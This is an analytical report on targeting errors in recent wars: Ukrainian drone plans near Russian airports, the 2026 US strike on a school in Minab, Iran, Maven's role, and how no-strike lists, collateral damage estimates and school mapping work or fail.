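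Armed forces and airlines fly many of the same types of aircraft. Russia's air force and civilian cargo companies both use the Il-76 transport, and their planes may differ only in paint and registration number. They also share airfields. Zhukovsky, a Moscow airport, handles passenger flights next to a flight-test centre. Suppose an airfield holds 98 civil aircraft and two military transports. A detector that finds both transports and wrongly flags 2% of the civil aircraft will raise two correct alarms and, on average, about two false ones. Civil Il-76s would probably cause most of the false alarms.

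Aircraft can also move while a drone is in flight. A drone takes nearly three hours to fly 500 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour. An airliner may spend only an hour at a gate, so a stand that held a military transport even in a photograph taken at launch could have held two other aircraft by the time the drone arrives. A drone programmed to attack the photographed position hits whatever is parked there now, which is an error of outdated data. If it is programmed to look for something resembling the photographed aircraft, it may pick a similar one on the next stand, which is an error of class.

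Attacking fixed objects such as fuel tanks avoids both problems, but people nearby are still at risk. An explosion at a fuel depot can reach aircraft on the apron, and a drone that drifts off course in its last seconds may hit one directly. The plan called for attacks at night, which adds to the difficulty because a camera then records lamps, reflections and deep shadow instead of the scene in a daytime satellite picture. A thermal camera would help, but it needs reference images that show heat.

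An army could test for these problems on its own airfields, but any error it missed could recur across the whole swarm. The official who denied the plan said that Ukraine's weapons weren't accurate enough, which is a good reason not to carry it out.

### When an airport or aircraft may lawfully be attacked

An airport is a civilian object unless it meets the test for a military objective in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, to which Ukraine and Russia are both parties. If air force transports use its runway, the runway can become a military objective, and so can the fuel store that supplies them. This doesn't make the passenger terminal or an airliner at its gate a lawful target. A military transport on the apron is a lawful target in principle, but if a full airliner is parked 50 metres away, the rule against excessive civilian harm may forbid the strike.

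The reported purpose of M&Ms fits this test badly, because Article 52 requires a definite *military* advantage, and pressure on wealthy travellers to change their president's mind is a political one. Zelensky argued publicly that Ukraine was exercising its right to self-defence by striking military targets and "the part of the economy that serves the war effort", according to the official English text of his speech, *Russian airspace will effectively be closing*, from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine. The right to self-defence explains why Ukraine may fight, but it doesn't decide which objects it may hit. His point about the economy is closer to the American view that an object which sustains the enemy's war effort can be a target. Many lawyers reject that view because it could cover nearly any profitable business.

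TV3 reports that some Ukrainian and Western officials thought Zelensky's limits were excessive given that Russia was hitting civilian objects in Ukraine. Their frustration is understandable, but the ban on reprisals applies to Ukraine too. Warning airlines beforehand could save lives, but an airliner is still a civilian object if its owner ignores the warning. Attacking it would be unlawful and possibly a war crime. It would not be piracy, which the law of the sea defines as violence by private crews for private ends.

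Flying drones near an airport without striking it is harder to judge. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and a drone passing an airport on its way to a refinery has done no violence to the airport. RMF24's *Zełenski nie zgodził się na ten wariant operacji M&M's* reports that one of Zelensky's advisers called the airport closures a "side effect" of strikes on other targets. But the presidential office had said in August that forcing closures was its objective at civilian airports. The more a commander plans flights to cause disruption, the less he can treat the danger to airliners as a by-product of a lawful strike. The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky vows 'Russian sky will be de facto closed'* reports that Putin called the Ukrainian campaign "state terrorism". The Protocol's ban on terror covers acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians,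 and airport delays fall well short of that. Commanders must still take constant care to spare civilians, including from the risk that a drone collides with an airliner.

### Closing the airspace

Closing airspace protects airliners in flight better than any classifier can, because a missile crew can't mistake an airliner for a drone if no airliners are there. Poland plans a no-fly zone more than ten kilometres deep along its eastern border to support a new procedure that lets pilots engage targets without seeing them first, based on radar data, allied intelligence, height and speed (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*). Dropping the visual check is much easier to justify where no civil aircraft should be than in busy airspace, where it would be reckless.

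The Chicago Convention gives each state sovereignty over its airspace, so only Russia can close Russian airspace. Ukraine can't close it, even if it makes flying there dangerous, and neither can the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for civil flying. Ukraine's foreign minister said Kyiv had notified ICAO that Russian airspace was unsafe. Under ICAO's manual on conflict zones, the state that manages the airspace has the first duty to assess the danger, warn airlines and restrict flights if necessary. Airlines and their national regulators should then assess the risk for themselves instead of assuming that open airspace is safe. A government can also forbid its own airlines to enter another country's airspace.

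Russia closes its airports for hours at a time. Reuters counted almost 280 occasions in 2026 when the authorities restricted at least one of Moscow's three largest airports (*Escalating Ukrainian drone attacks shrink traffic at Moscow airports*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). Take-offs and landings there still fell by only 3.6% in the first 11 months of the year. Closures were unusually long in the first two weeks of October, when the Russian outlet Agentstvo counted 101 hours of them across Moscow's four airports, compared with 46 in the whole of September. Even so, the airports were open for more than 92% of their combined 1,344 hours in those two weeks.

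Justin Bronk, an aviation analyst at the think tank RUSI, expected this pattern. He argues in RUSI's *Russian airspace becoming unsafe for commercial airlines, Zelenskyy says* (2026) that small surprise drone waves can force periodic closures, while a sustained attack would become predictable and easier to stop.

Most foreign airlines that serve Russia have kept flying there. Only Air Tanzania suspended its Moscow flights after the September warning, while Emirates and Flydubai continued theirs. Beardsworth counts roughly 60 foreign airlines from 37 countries that still serve Russia, on routes that remain lucrative because sanctions have removed much of the competition. Airlines from China, Turkey and the Gulf also save time and fuel by crossing Russia, according to L'Orient Today's *Zelenskiy says Ukrainian drones have effectively closed Russian airspace*. Each month without a crash makes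 the decision to stay look better than it may be, which is much the same reason airlines were still crossing eastern Ukraine in July 2014.

Closing Russia's airports protects passengers but also gives Ukraine what it wants, which puts further pressure on officials to close them late and reopen them early. A late closure leaves aircraft in the air. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that at least 25 arriving planes had to divert during one Sunday evening alarm that shut all four Moscow airports.

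Closing an airport also keeps departing aircraft on the ground, sometimes with passengers aboard, where a drone could still hit them. On 14 October, when nearly 500 drones flew towards Moscow, airlines took everyone off their planes at Vnukovo, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Massive drone swarm targets Moscow, shutting down four major airports* (2026). Emptying the planes protects passengers from a strike on the apron, but it takes time and sends them back into a crowded terminal.

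## How a school comes to be listed as a military target

People do most of the work of identifying a target once, early on, and then reuse the result until somebody questions it. A school can therefore remain wrongly listed as a military target, even though it stays in place, can be studied for years, and should be easier to identify than an aircraft on an apron. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, that American records still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

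### Building a fixed target

A fixed target starts as an entry in a database. The main American database has for many years been the Modernized Integrated Database, where each installation has a number, a name, a location and a code for its function. Analysts fill in the entry from satellite pictures, intercepted messages and informants' reports, often in peacetime and for countries the United States may never fight. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, maintains a target list that goes back decades, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

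An entry can go out of date for only part of a site. If the owners of a naval base wall off one corner for a clinic, the entry is still right about most of the compound but wrong about that corner until somebody notices the wall in a newer image and corrects the entry.

When planners decide to attack the compound, specialists choose aim points, usually individual buildings, and measure exact coordinates for each. Military lawyers then review the target. Military experts told Albergotti that the Minab building would have come off the list if the lawyers had known it was a school. But a lawyer whose file describes a naval headquarters has no reason to object. The estimate of civilian harm also depends on the building being identified correctly. It mainly covers people near the target, so if the target itself is a school, planners may count the children inside as military staff.

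In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people review the targets again. If reviewers notice something odd, they commonly request a further check with computer vision, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. The software is good at finding changes that people overlook, but its usefulness is limited because it runs only after a person has become suspicious.

Much of this work now takes place in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that grew out of the Pentagon's image-recognition project. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and that planners use it between the first intelligence work and the later reviews. Albergotti adds that it can suggest targets, help staff rank them and compare options for fuel and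 munitions. It also uses language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents.

Maven's image recognition matters less here, because the software doesn't need to recognise a building that is already in the database. Maven can put the site on the planner's map with the label an analyst gave it years ago.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school was less than 100 yards from the naval installation. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures, which Livingstone cites, a wall between the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial pictures show that the separating walls and entrances were apparently finished by 2017. A picture from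 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

The school could be found in public sources. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that it had a website, and that archived copies of the site place it next to the Guard's compound. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

At least one American analyst had noticed the changes too. Bloomberg reported that the analyst recorded them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The note might have saved the school, but more than six years later the planners were working from a different record.

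28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 am, according to the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) summarises the mission's report in detail. YAC News is a campaigning outlet, but news agencies confirm the main findings. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had since moved. The mission describes the interval between the two strikes as brief, while a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gives it as about 40 minutes.

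President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor a blast next door explains the damage, so the remaining explanation is that the building was misidentified.

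Nobody has produced a final death toll, and most of the figures come from Iranian authorities. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died. State media later reported 168 dead, most of them children. The mission uses a figure of 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* attributes that count to Minab's prosecutor, who announced it on 9 April. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The highest of the common figures, 175, appears in a letter from Democratic members of Congress that the Office of Representative Crow (2026) published in October.

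The Iranian news agency Mehr has published a breakdown of the 156 deaths by Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who wants to impeach the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He counts 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that only sources close to the regime had confirmed any toll, and that the number of new graves did not match it. Her doubts are a reason to treat the exact numbers with care, but Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon inquiry do not dispute that well over a hundred children died.

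Zand also said that the school was for children of the Guard's navy personnel and that Iran was using the children as shields. Even if their parents were officers, the pupils were civilians. The mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes, and neither did Human Rights Watch, as quoted by Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### What the inquiries have found

In findings published on 17 September, the UN mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission called the conduct reckless because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. The mission did not find that anyone had set out to kill children. Its report is not legally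 binding. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense" and that the State Department gave the findings no credibility.

The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of an old database entry, because a tip about a commander would normally be recent. They could both be true if planners picked the naval compound because of the commander and then took its boundaries from the old record, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they did.

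The Pentagon's inquiry began in March. Stewart and Ali reported that by the end of the first week of the war, American investigators thought US forces were likely responsible for the school strike. Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

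Officials with direct involvement in the investigation told Bloomberg that they had found no single catastrophic decision. They described several failures that built on one another:

- The record of the site was out of date, although the changes had been visible from space for almost a decade.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one.
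- Some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
- Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site.

Those teams map civilian surroundings and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Biden administration had expanded them after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, in another case of misidentification. Hegseth then cut staff across several of the teams by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and commanders had also decided to keep the group out of the planning. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error. A team would have had a good chance of noticing the playground if it had worked from a current picture, but it might have missed it if it had started from the same old record.

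All these findings come from officials who spoke anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew. Some may have wanted to discredit Hegseth's cuts. The physical evidence supports the first item on the list much better than the third, which depends on what people at headquarters were thinking.

The investigators' report has been nearly complete for months. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The inquiry was officially still under way. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's version would restrict Hegseth's travel money until his department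 releases information, according to Stassis's *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). Congress had not agreed on the bill by 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By early December the Pentagon had apparently not released the report or publicly accepted responsibility. Iran says it is pursuing legal action over the strike in the United States and four European countries.

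### Old data or too much speed

Within days of the strike, critics were blaming artificial intelligence, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth how far the military had used it. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, instead blamed the people who collect intelligence and maintain the lists. They thought AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite pictures could have revealed the school.

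The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, which a simple product makes clear:

strikes on wrongly listed sites = number of targets × share of entries that are wrong × share of wrong entries that reviewers miss

In a hypothetical campaign against 1,000 targets, if 0.5% of the entries on the target list are wrong and reviewers miss a fifth of those errors, an average of one strike hits a wrongly listed site. If haste makes reviewers miss three fifths of the errors, the average rises to three. With 300 targets and reviewers who miss only a fifth, it would be 0.3. Those who blame people and old data are mainly talking about the error rate in the list. Those who blame AI say that it increases the number of targets and, by leaving people less time, the share of errors that reviewers miss.

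The evidence on the second factor is strong. The entry was wrong because nobody had corrected it, and there is no sign that software invented it or mislabelled a picture. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The claim that software could have caught the error is plausible but weaker. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, these have already found some anomalies, but nobody has published how many, or how many false alarms came with them. False alarms could be a serious problem, because most military compounds acquire a new wall, roof or gate over ten years, and a program that flagged every change would flag most of them. A useful program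 would have to pick out the changes that suggest a school, and the painted playground and the website would both help with that.

There is also good evidence that AI-enabled software sped up the work. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people involved in the inquiry said. Jack Shanahan, a retired officer and Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that militaries risk relying too heavily on machine outputs and cutting short human review. Bloomberg's account, six months later, suggests that this happened at CENTCOM.

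Speed alone doesn't explain why this school was on the list. The Guard's navy was one of CENTCOM's highest priorities, so its compound in Minab might have been included even if the list had held only 300 targets. Maven made a huge first strike easier to carry out, but the administration ordered it and could have allowed more time or kept more reviewers.

The headline of Albergotti's article, that humans and not AI are to blame, therefore goes further than the later evidence allows. People made the error, but the software seems to have helped it go uncorrected, because staff believed that Maven was checking for something it had not been built to check. This would be a failure of training and supervision as much as of technology. Adding a warning function would not necessarily fix it, because staff who trust such a function may look less closely at the targets it doesn't flag.

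Much about Maven's role is still unknown. Bloomberg's sources said that staff fed the site into Maven and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day, but they did not say whether an algorithm or an officer ranked it. It is unclear whether the screen showed the age of the intelligence, whether a language model summarised the file, and whether anyone asked for the computer-vision comparison. No one has explained who chose the school building as an aim point. That person or someone else would normally have needed a picture of the building to measure its coordinates. A recent picture should have shown the playground, but if the picture was more than ten years old, it may have contributed as much to the misidentification as the outdated label did.

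### The same errors before AI: Belgrade and Kunduz

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that an intelligence officer had the right street address but no coordinates. The officer estimated the position on a map from the house numbers on parallel streets and identified the wrong building. Reviewers missed the error because their databases still placed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

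The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade weakens the argument that more time would have saved the school in Minab. The embassy bombing was the result of the only target the CIA proposed during the war, and that target still passed every review. CIA director George Tenet said that an intelligence officer had questioned the location and telephoned colleagues about it, but his warnings didn't stop the attack. Someone inside the system had doubts before the Minab strike too. In both cases, reviewers checked an outdated record against other outdated records, so their agreement was weak evidence that the target was correct.

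A different kind of error led an American AC-130 gunship to attack a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), on 3 October 2015. The gunship fired for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a different building, held by the Taliban. According to the investigation that CENTCOM released in April 2016, the crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing, and the aircraft's data link had failed. When the crew entered the correct coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field, apparently because the aircraft had moved away to avoid a possible missile. The crew then looked for a large building that matched the spoken description and settled on the hospital.

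The records were right this time. MSF had sent the military the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew didn't have the list on board. A better database would not have helped, because the crew was looking at the wrong building. An onboard classifier searching for "a large building" near those coordinates could have made the same choice.

### Maven in Somalia

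People made both errors without AI, so Minab alone cannot show whether AI makes them more common. That requires comparing many strikes. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, attempted this for Somalia in November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses December 2017 as its starting point, the date Katrina Manson's book on the project gives for the military's introduction of Maven at Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used. Engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar landscape is a less likely source of error there than it was in Ukraine.

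*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published by The Intercept, concludes that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction. It also claims there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say it did.

The rise does not show that Maven caused the deaths, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the rules meant to protect civilians from strikes. The air campaign then grew from 35 strikes in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, by US Africa Command's count. With more strikes under looser rules, civilian deaths could have risen even without Maven.

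Counting deaths per strike would remove part of this problem. Suppose 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in one period and 50 strikes kill 25 in the next. Deaths have risen by 150%, but the rate is still one death for every two strikes. However, if Maven found the extra targets, it helped cause the extra strikes, and the rate would hide the harm that critics of faster targeting worry about.

Changes in reporting can also distort the comparison. If journalists and relatives document more deaths in later years, the recorded toll rises even if the true toll doesn't. The same weaknesses apply to any claim that Maven saved lives, so the study's more modest finding, that there is no evidence of a reduction in deaths, is easier to defend than its headline claim.

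Individual cases can show more about the software's role. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people then misjudged who was in it, which they could not have done if Maven had missed it too.

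A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same country and the same months, but the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is still classified. Researchers would also need to know why commanders used the software in some strikes and not others, since they may have turned to it when a target was hard to identify. The Maven of 2017 mainly labelled objects in drone video, so its record in Somalia is weak evidence of how well a program assembles target lists from old database entries.

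## No-strike lists and protective markings

The hospital in Kunduz was on the American no-strike list, but the gunship's crew didn't have the list on board. The school in Minab either had no entry of its own or had one that nobody acted on. List entries and red crosses on roofs both identify protected places to an attacker, so neither helps if the attacker doesn't check for them.

### What is on the American list

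The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for American commands that the Pentagon later released, sets out in detail how such a list works. Newer editions may differ. The 2015 edition has two categories of protected facility:

| Category | Facilities |
|---|---|
| I, more sensitive | Embassies; religious, cultural and historical sites; premises of the UN and aid organisations; hospitals and clinics, including military ones; schools, universities and nurseries; refugee camps; prisons; plants that could release toxic chemicals; dams and dykes; facilities that keep astronauts safe |
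| II, less sensitive | Housing; stadiums, markets and other meeting places; utilities, filling stations, police stations and banks; food stores |

A filling station like the one in Zaporizhzhia would fall into Category II.

Staff build the no-strike list by querying the Modernized Integrated Database for every record with one of the core function codes, such as hospitals, schools and dams. A command can add other categories. The published codes cover metro systems and ferries but not airports. The list could not include an airliner in flight because it is a list of places.

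Fixed targets and no-strike sites come from the same database, so one error can corrupt both lists. If an analyst once filed a school under the code for a naval base, the school looks like a target, and a query for schools won't return it, so it is left off the no-strike list.

### Adding and removing an entry

American units, other government departments and allies can nominate a site for the no-strike list, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect some nominations to come by phone, by email or in person. Analysts under the Defense Intelligence Agency check each nomination, and the regional commander approves the list. If a site is at risk, the command may add it before anyone has verified it.

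An entry must give the country, an identification number, the function code, a name, the coordinates and the method used to measure them. A good nomination also includes the outline of the site, the number of people there and their working hours. The agency's analysts check for duplicates, wrong codes and coordinates that only point to the middle of a city.

A clinic or school on a military base needs its own record, and staff must assume it is protected until somebody confirms otherwise. Under this rule, the compound in Minab would have had one record for the base and another for the school. But analysts have to find the school first, and they start their search around places already on a target list. Without a target list or search area, they may work through cities by size, starting with the capital and reaching towns of under 20,000 people last.

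If soldiers move into a listed school, analysts add a second, "hostile" code next to the school code. The regional commander or a delegate then takes the school off the no-strike list and records the time and the reason. Troops under fire from the building don't have to wait for the removal, and neither does a commander who has confirmed intelligence of military use and no time to wait.

If the school shows no sign of returning to civilian use within 12 months, the instruction advises commands to have the protected record deleted, although analysts should keep the site under review. This seems risky because analysts may not learn that the soldiers have left. If pupils return after the record is deleted, someone has to notice and nominate the school again.

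### Estimating harm around a target

A listed site near a target doesn't rule out an attack, but it requires a closer collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians and protected objects. An analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for protected objects inside it. At level 1, the radius is wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If the area contains no protected objects, the estimate is "low" and the attack needs no special restrictions.

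If something protected lies inside the area, the analyst moves up a level and tries to shrink the area. At level 2 the analyst considers precision-guided weapons in general, and at level 3 particular weapons. Level 4 adds restrictions, such as a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the building, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. If protected objects are still at risk, the analyst estimates at level 5 how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. When that number exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement, the decision goes to a higher authority.

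A low estimate still leaves some risk. For the first three levels, it means that a person standing in the open outside the hazard area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The radius also includes an allowance for error:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If 90% of weapons land within 6 metres of the aim point, and the target's true position is within 8 metres of its recorded one 90% of the time, the total error is √(36 + 64) = 10 metres. The formula does not account for errors in the school's position, so it relies heavily on another rule, which requires no-strike entries to be as accurate as target coordinates.

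The method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. It doesn't apply to aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, which include those on the AC-130 that attacked the Kunduz hospital. Analysts should work from images less than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, and must tell the commander about the extra risk if they can't. According to a footnote, this rule does not set a standard for refreshing the database.

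The biggest limitation of a collateral damage estimate is in its first step, positive identification, where the analyst only confirms that someone has identified the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note, citing feedback from operations, that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. Estimating the harm around a target therefore does little to address the main cause of these incidents.

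### The automated proximity check

Software can do the first search for protected sites near a proposed target in moments. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir program that searches a circle around a target the user enters for records of schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian buildings. The program always searches the no-strike list. The user chooses the other data sets, sets the radius and decides how many such checks to run during planning.

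Suppose that a rocket store stands in the middle of a town, and that staff search within 300 metres of it. The map is invented:

| Site | Position relative to the store | True distance | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 120 m east, 160 m north | 200 m | Correct | Alert |
| School | 90 m west, 120 m south | 150 m | None | No alert |
| Orphanage | 240 m east, 70 m south | 250 m | Has the coordinates of the town hall, 900 m from the store | No alert |
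| Tented refugee camp | 300 m west, 400 m north | 500 m | Correct | No alert |

The planner gets one alert, chooses a smaller bomb to reduce the risk to the clinic, and may well believe he has dealt with the problem. He doesn't learn about the school, although it is the closest of the four.

A search within 600 metres would find the camp, where canvas gives people no protection from fragments, but not the school or the orphanage. It would also cover four times the area of a 300-metre search. With 20 listed sites per square kilometre, a 300-metre circle contains about six of them and a 600-metre circle about 23. Staff who get 23 alerts per target will probably read each one less carefully.

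The check also depends on the coordinates that staff enter. If a crew later aims at a different building, as the crew over Kunduz did, a search around the original target does not protect that building.

An alert is most useful for catching misidentification when it shows a distance of zero between the target and a protected site. If one data set lists a barracks and another lists a school in the same place, at least one is wrong, and a person can investigate before the strike. This works only if the second data set is independent of the first. Palantir's engineers accept that the no-strike list can be out of date, and suggest adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. An optional AI tool looks for signs of civilians in this material, and staff confirm or reject what it finds.

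An alert starts a review but doesn't block the strike. The commander whose rank matches the estimated harm can still approve it, though only the regional commander or a delegate can take a protected site off the list. Warnings about old data seem easier to dismiss. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) relays a claim by CNN's sources that senior officers set aside built-in alerts about outdated records before the Minab strike. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

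David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations over Afghanistan, likes such tools but doubts that they would apply in a war with China, where there would be thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He has a point about the workload. If 10,000 targets a day each produced six alerts, and each alert took a person two minutes to answer, the work would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people on eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of staff, but possible for a force that can strike 10,000 targets a day. Deptula also argues that the important targets in such a war would be deep bunkers far from civilians. That may be true of a missile force's headquarters, but it is much less likely for ports, railway yards and the other targets on a list that long.

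### Finding the schools that nobody has listed

Many governments don't know where all their schools are. *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (2024) gives the example of Kenya, which has coordinates for only about 7,000 of an estimated 33,000 schools. The work is part of Giga, a UNICEF and International Telecommunication Union project to connect every school to the internet by 2030. Although the work is unrelated to targeting, a no-strike list needs the same location data.

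Open maps are the cheapest source of school locations. The Giga researchers combined OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, with other public data sets and used the result to train a network on satellite images that people had labelled only as containing a school or not. They got coordinates by finding the part of each image that led the network to classify the image as containing a school. Government partners then confirm or reject the proposed sites on a web map.

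In *Signal from Space*, Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues (2026) adapted detectors already trained on other images to a new country, using few labelled examples. They report strong performance in Lesotho, which is encouraging for a small and peaceful country but doesn't show how well the method would work on damaged schools in a war zone.

A false positive from a school detector does much less harm than one from a weapon's target detector. A planner may waste an hour checking a warehouse that the software labeled as a school, whereas children may die if the software misses a real one. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold and accept many false positives. Of the 26,000 Kenyan schools without coordinates, a detector with 80% recall would miss 5,200, while one with 95% recall would miss 1,300.

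The Giga researchers say that schools usually have a recognisable layout from above, though it differs between countries. This probably helps more in telling a school from houses and shops than from a barracks with a parade ground. A school in a basement or a rented flat has no such layout. A type of school that volunteers seldom map will also be rare in the training data, so a model trained on that data may fail to detect the same schools that are missing from the maps.

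No-strike lists also need accurate positions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider coordinates from standard five-metre imagery too inaccurate for automated damage estimates. When a building is detected in satellite imagery, an analyst should therefore measure its position before adding it to the list.

Aid groups often know about sites that satellites miss, such as a clinic in a basement or a school that moved last week. But any list of vulnerable places is also useful to someone who wants to attack them. During the war in Syria, the United Nations gave the coordinates of hospitals to Russia, among others, so that pilots would avoid them. Air strikes later hit several of those hospitals, and doctors feared that the coordinates they had supplied were being used to choose targets. A UN inquiry concluded in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had probably carried out some of the strikes.

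Those who favor sharing hospital locations usually answer the concern that this helps attackers by arguing that an air force that wants to bomb hospitals can find most of them without help, and that once notified, it can no longer claim ignorance in court. This is convincing for a large hospital that has stood on the same street for decades, but much weaker for a hidden clinic whose best protection is that the attacker doesn't know where it is. Whether to list a clinic depends on whether its staff fear a mistake or a deliberate attack more, and they can judge that better than the people who maintain the list.

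Satellite detection makes secrecy harder to keep. The system that Elmimouni and colleagues built finds mobile phone masts, which armies attack, as well as schools, and the same method could be used to find other kinds of sites.

### Red crosses and cameras

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal (a red diamond-shaped frame) mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings. Under the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, an attacker who recognises one of these emblems must not attack the people or objects it marks unless they have lost their protection. Other emblems cover cultural property, civil defence, and dams and nuclear power stations. The Geneva Conventions provide no emblem for ordinary schools, and marking one with a red cross would be a misuse of the emblem.

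Protective emblems were designed for people to recognise. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that they "appear to be absent" from the data used to train military targeting software, or that the software treats them as background. According to the article, the Pentagon also doesn't specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, so nobody tests for it. The claim about the emblems is an informed judgement, since the article offers no measurements and outsiders can't inspect the training data. It is plausible because training is unlikely to teach a classifier to recognise a symbol that never affects whether its answer counts as right.

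The article proposes pass-or-fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also proposes that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) help set standards for training data. Adding a "red cross" class to a detector is easy, but designers would also have to add a rule that breaks off the attack when the detector finds one. They would also have to decide how to treat the logos of hundreds of aid organisations, most of which have no special status in law. Aid convoys especially need to be recognised because they travel in columns, sometimes in armoured vehicles, and can look like military traffic.

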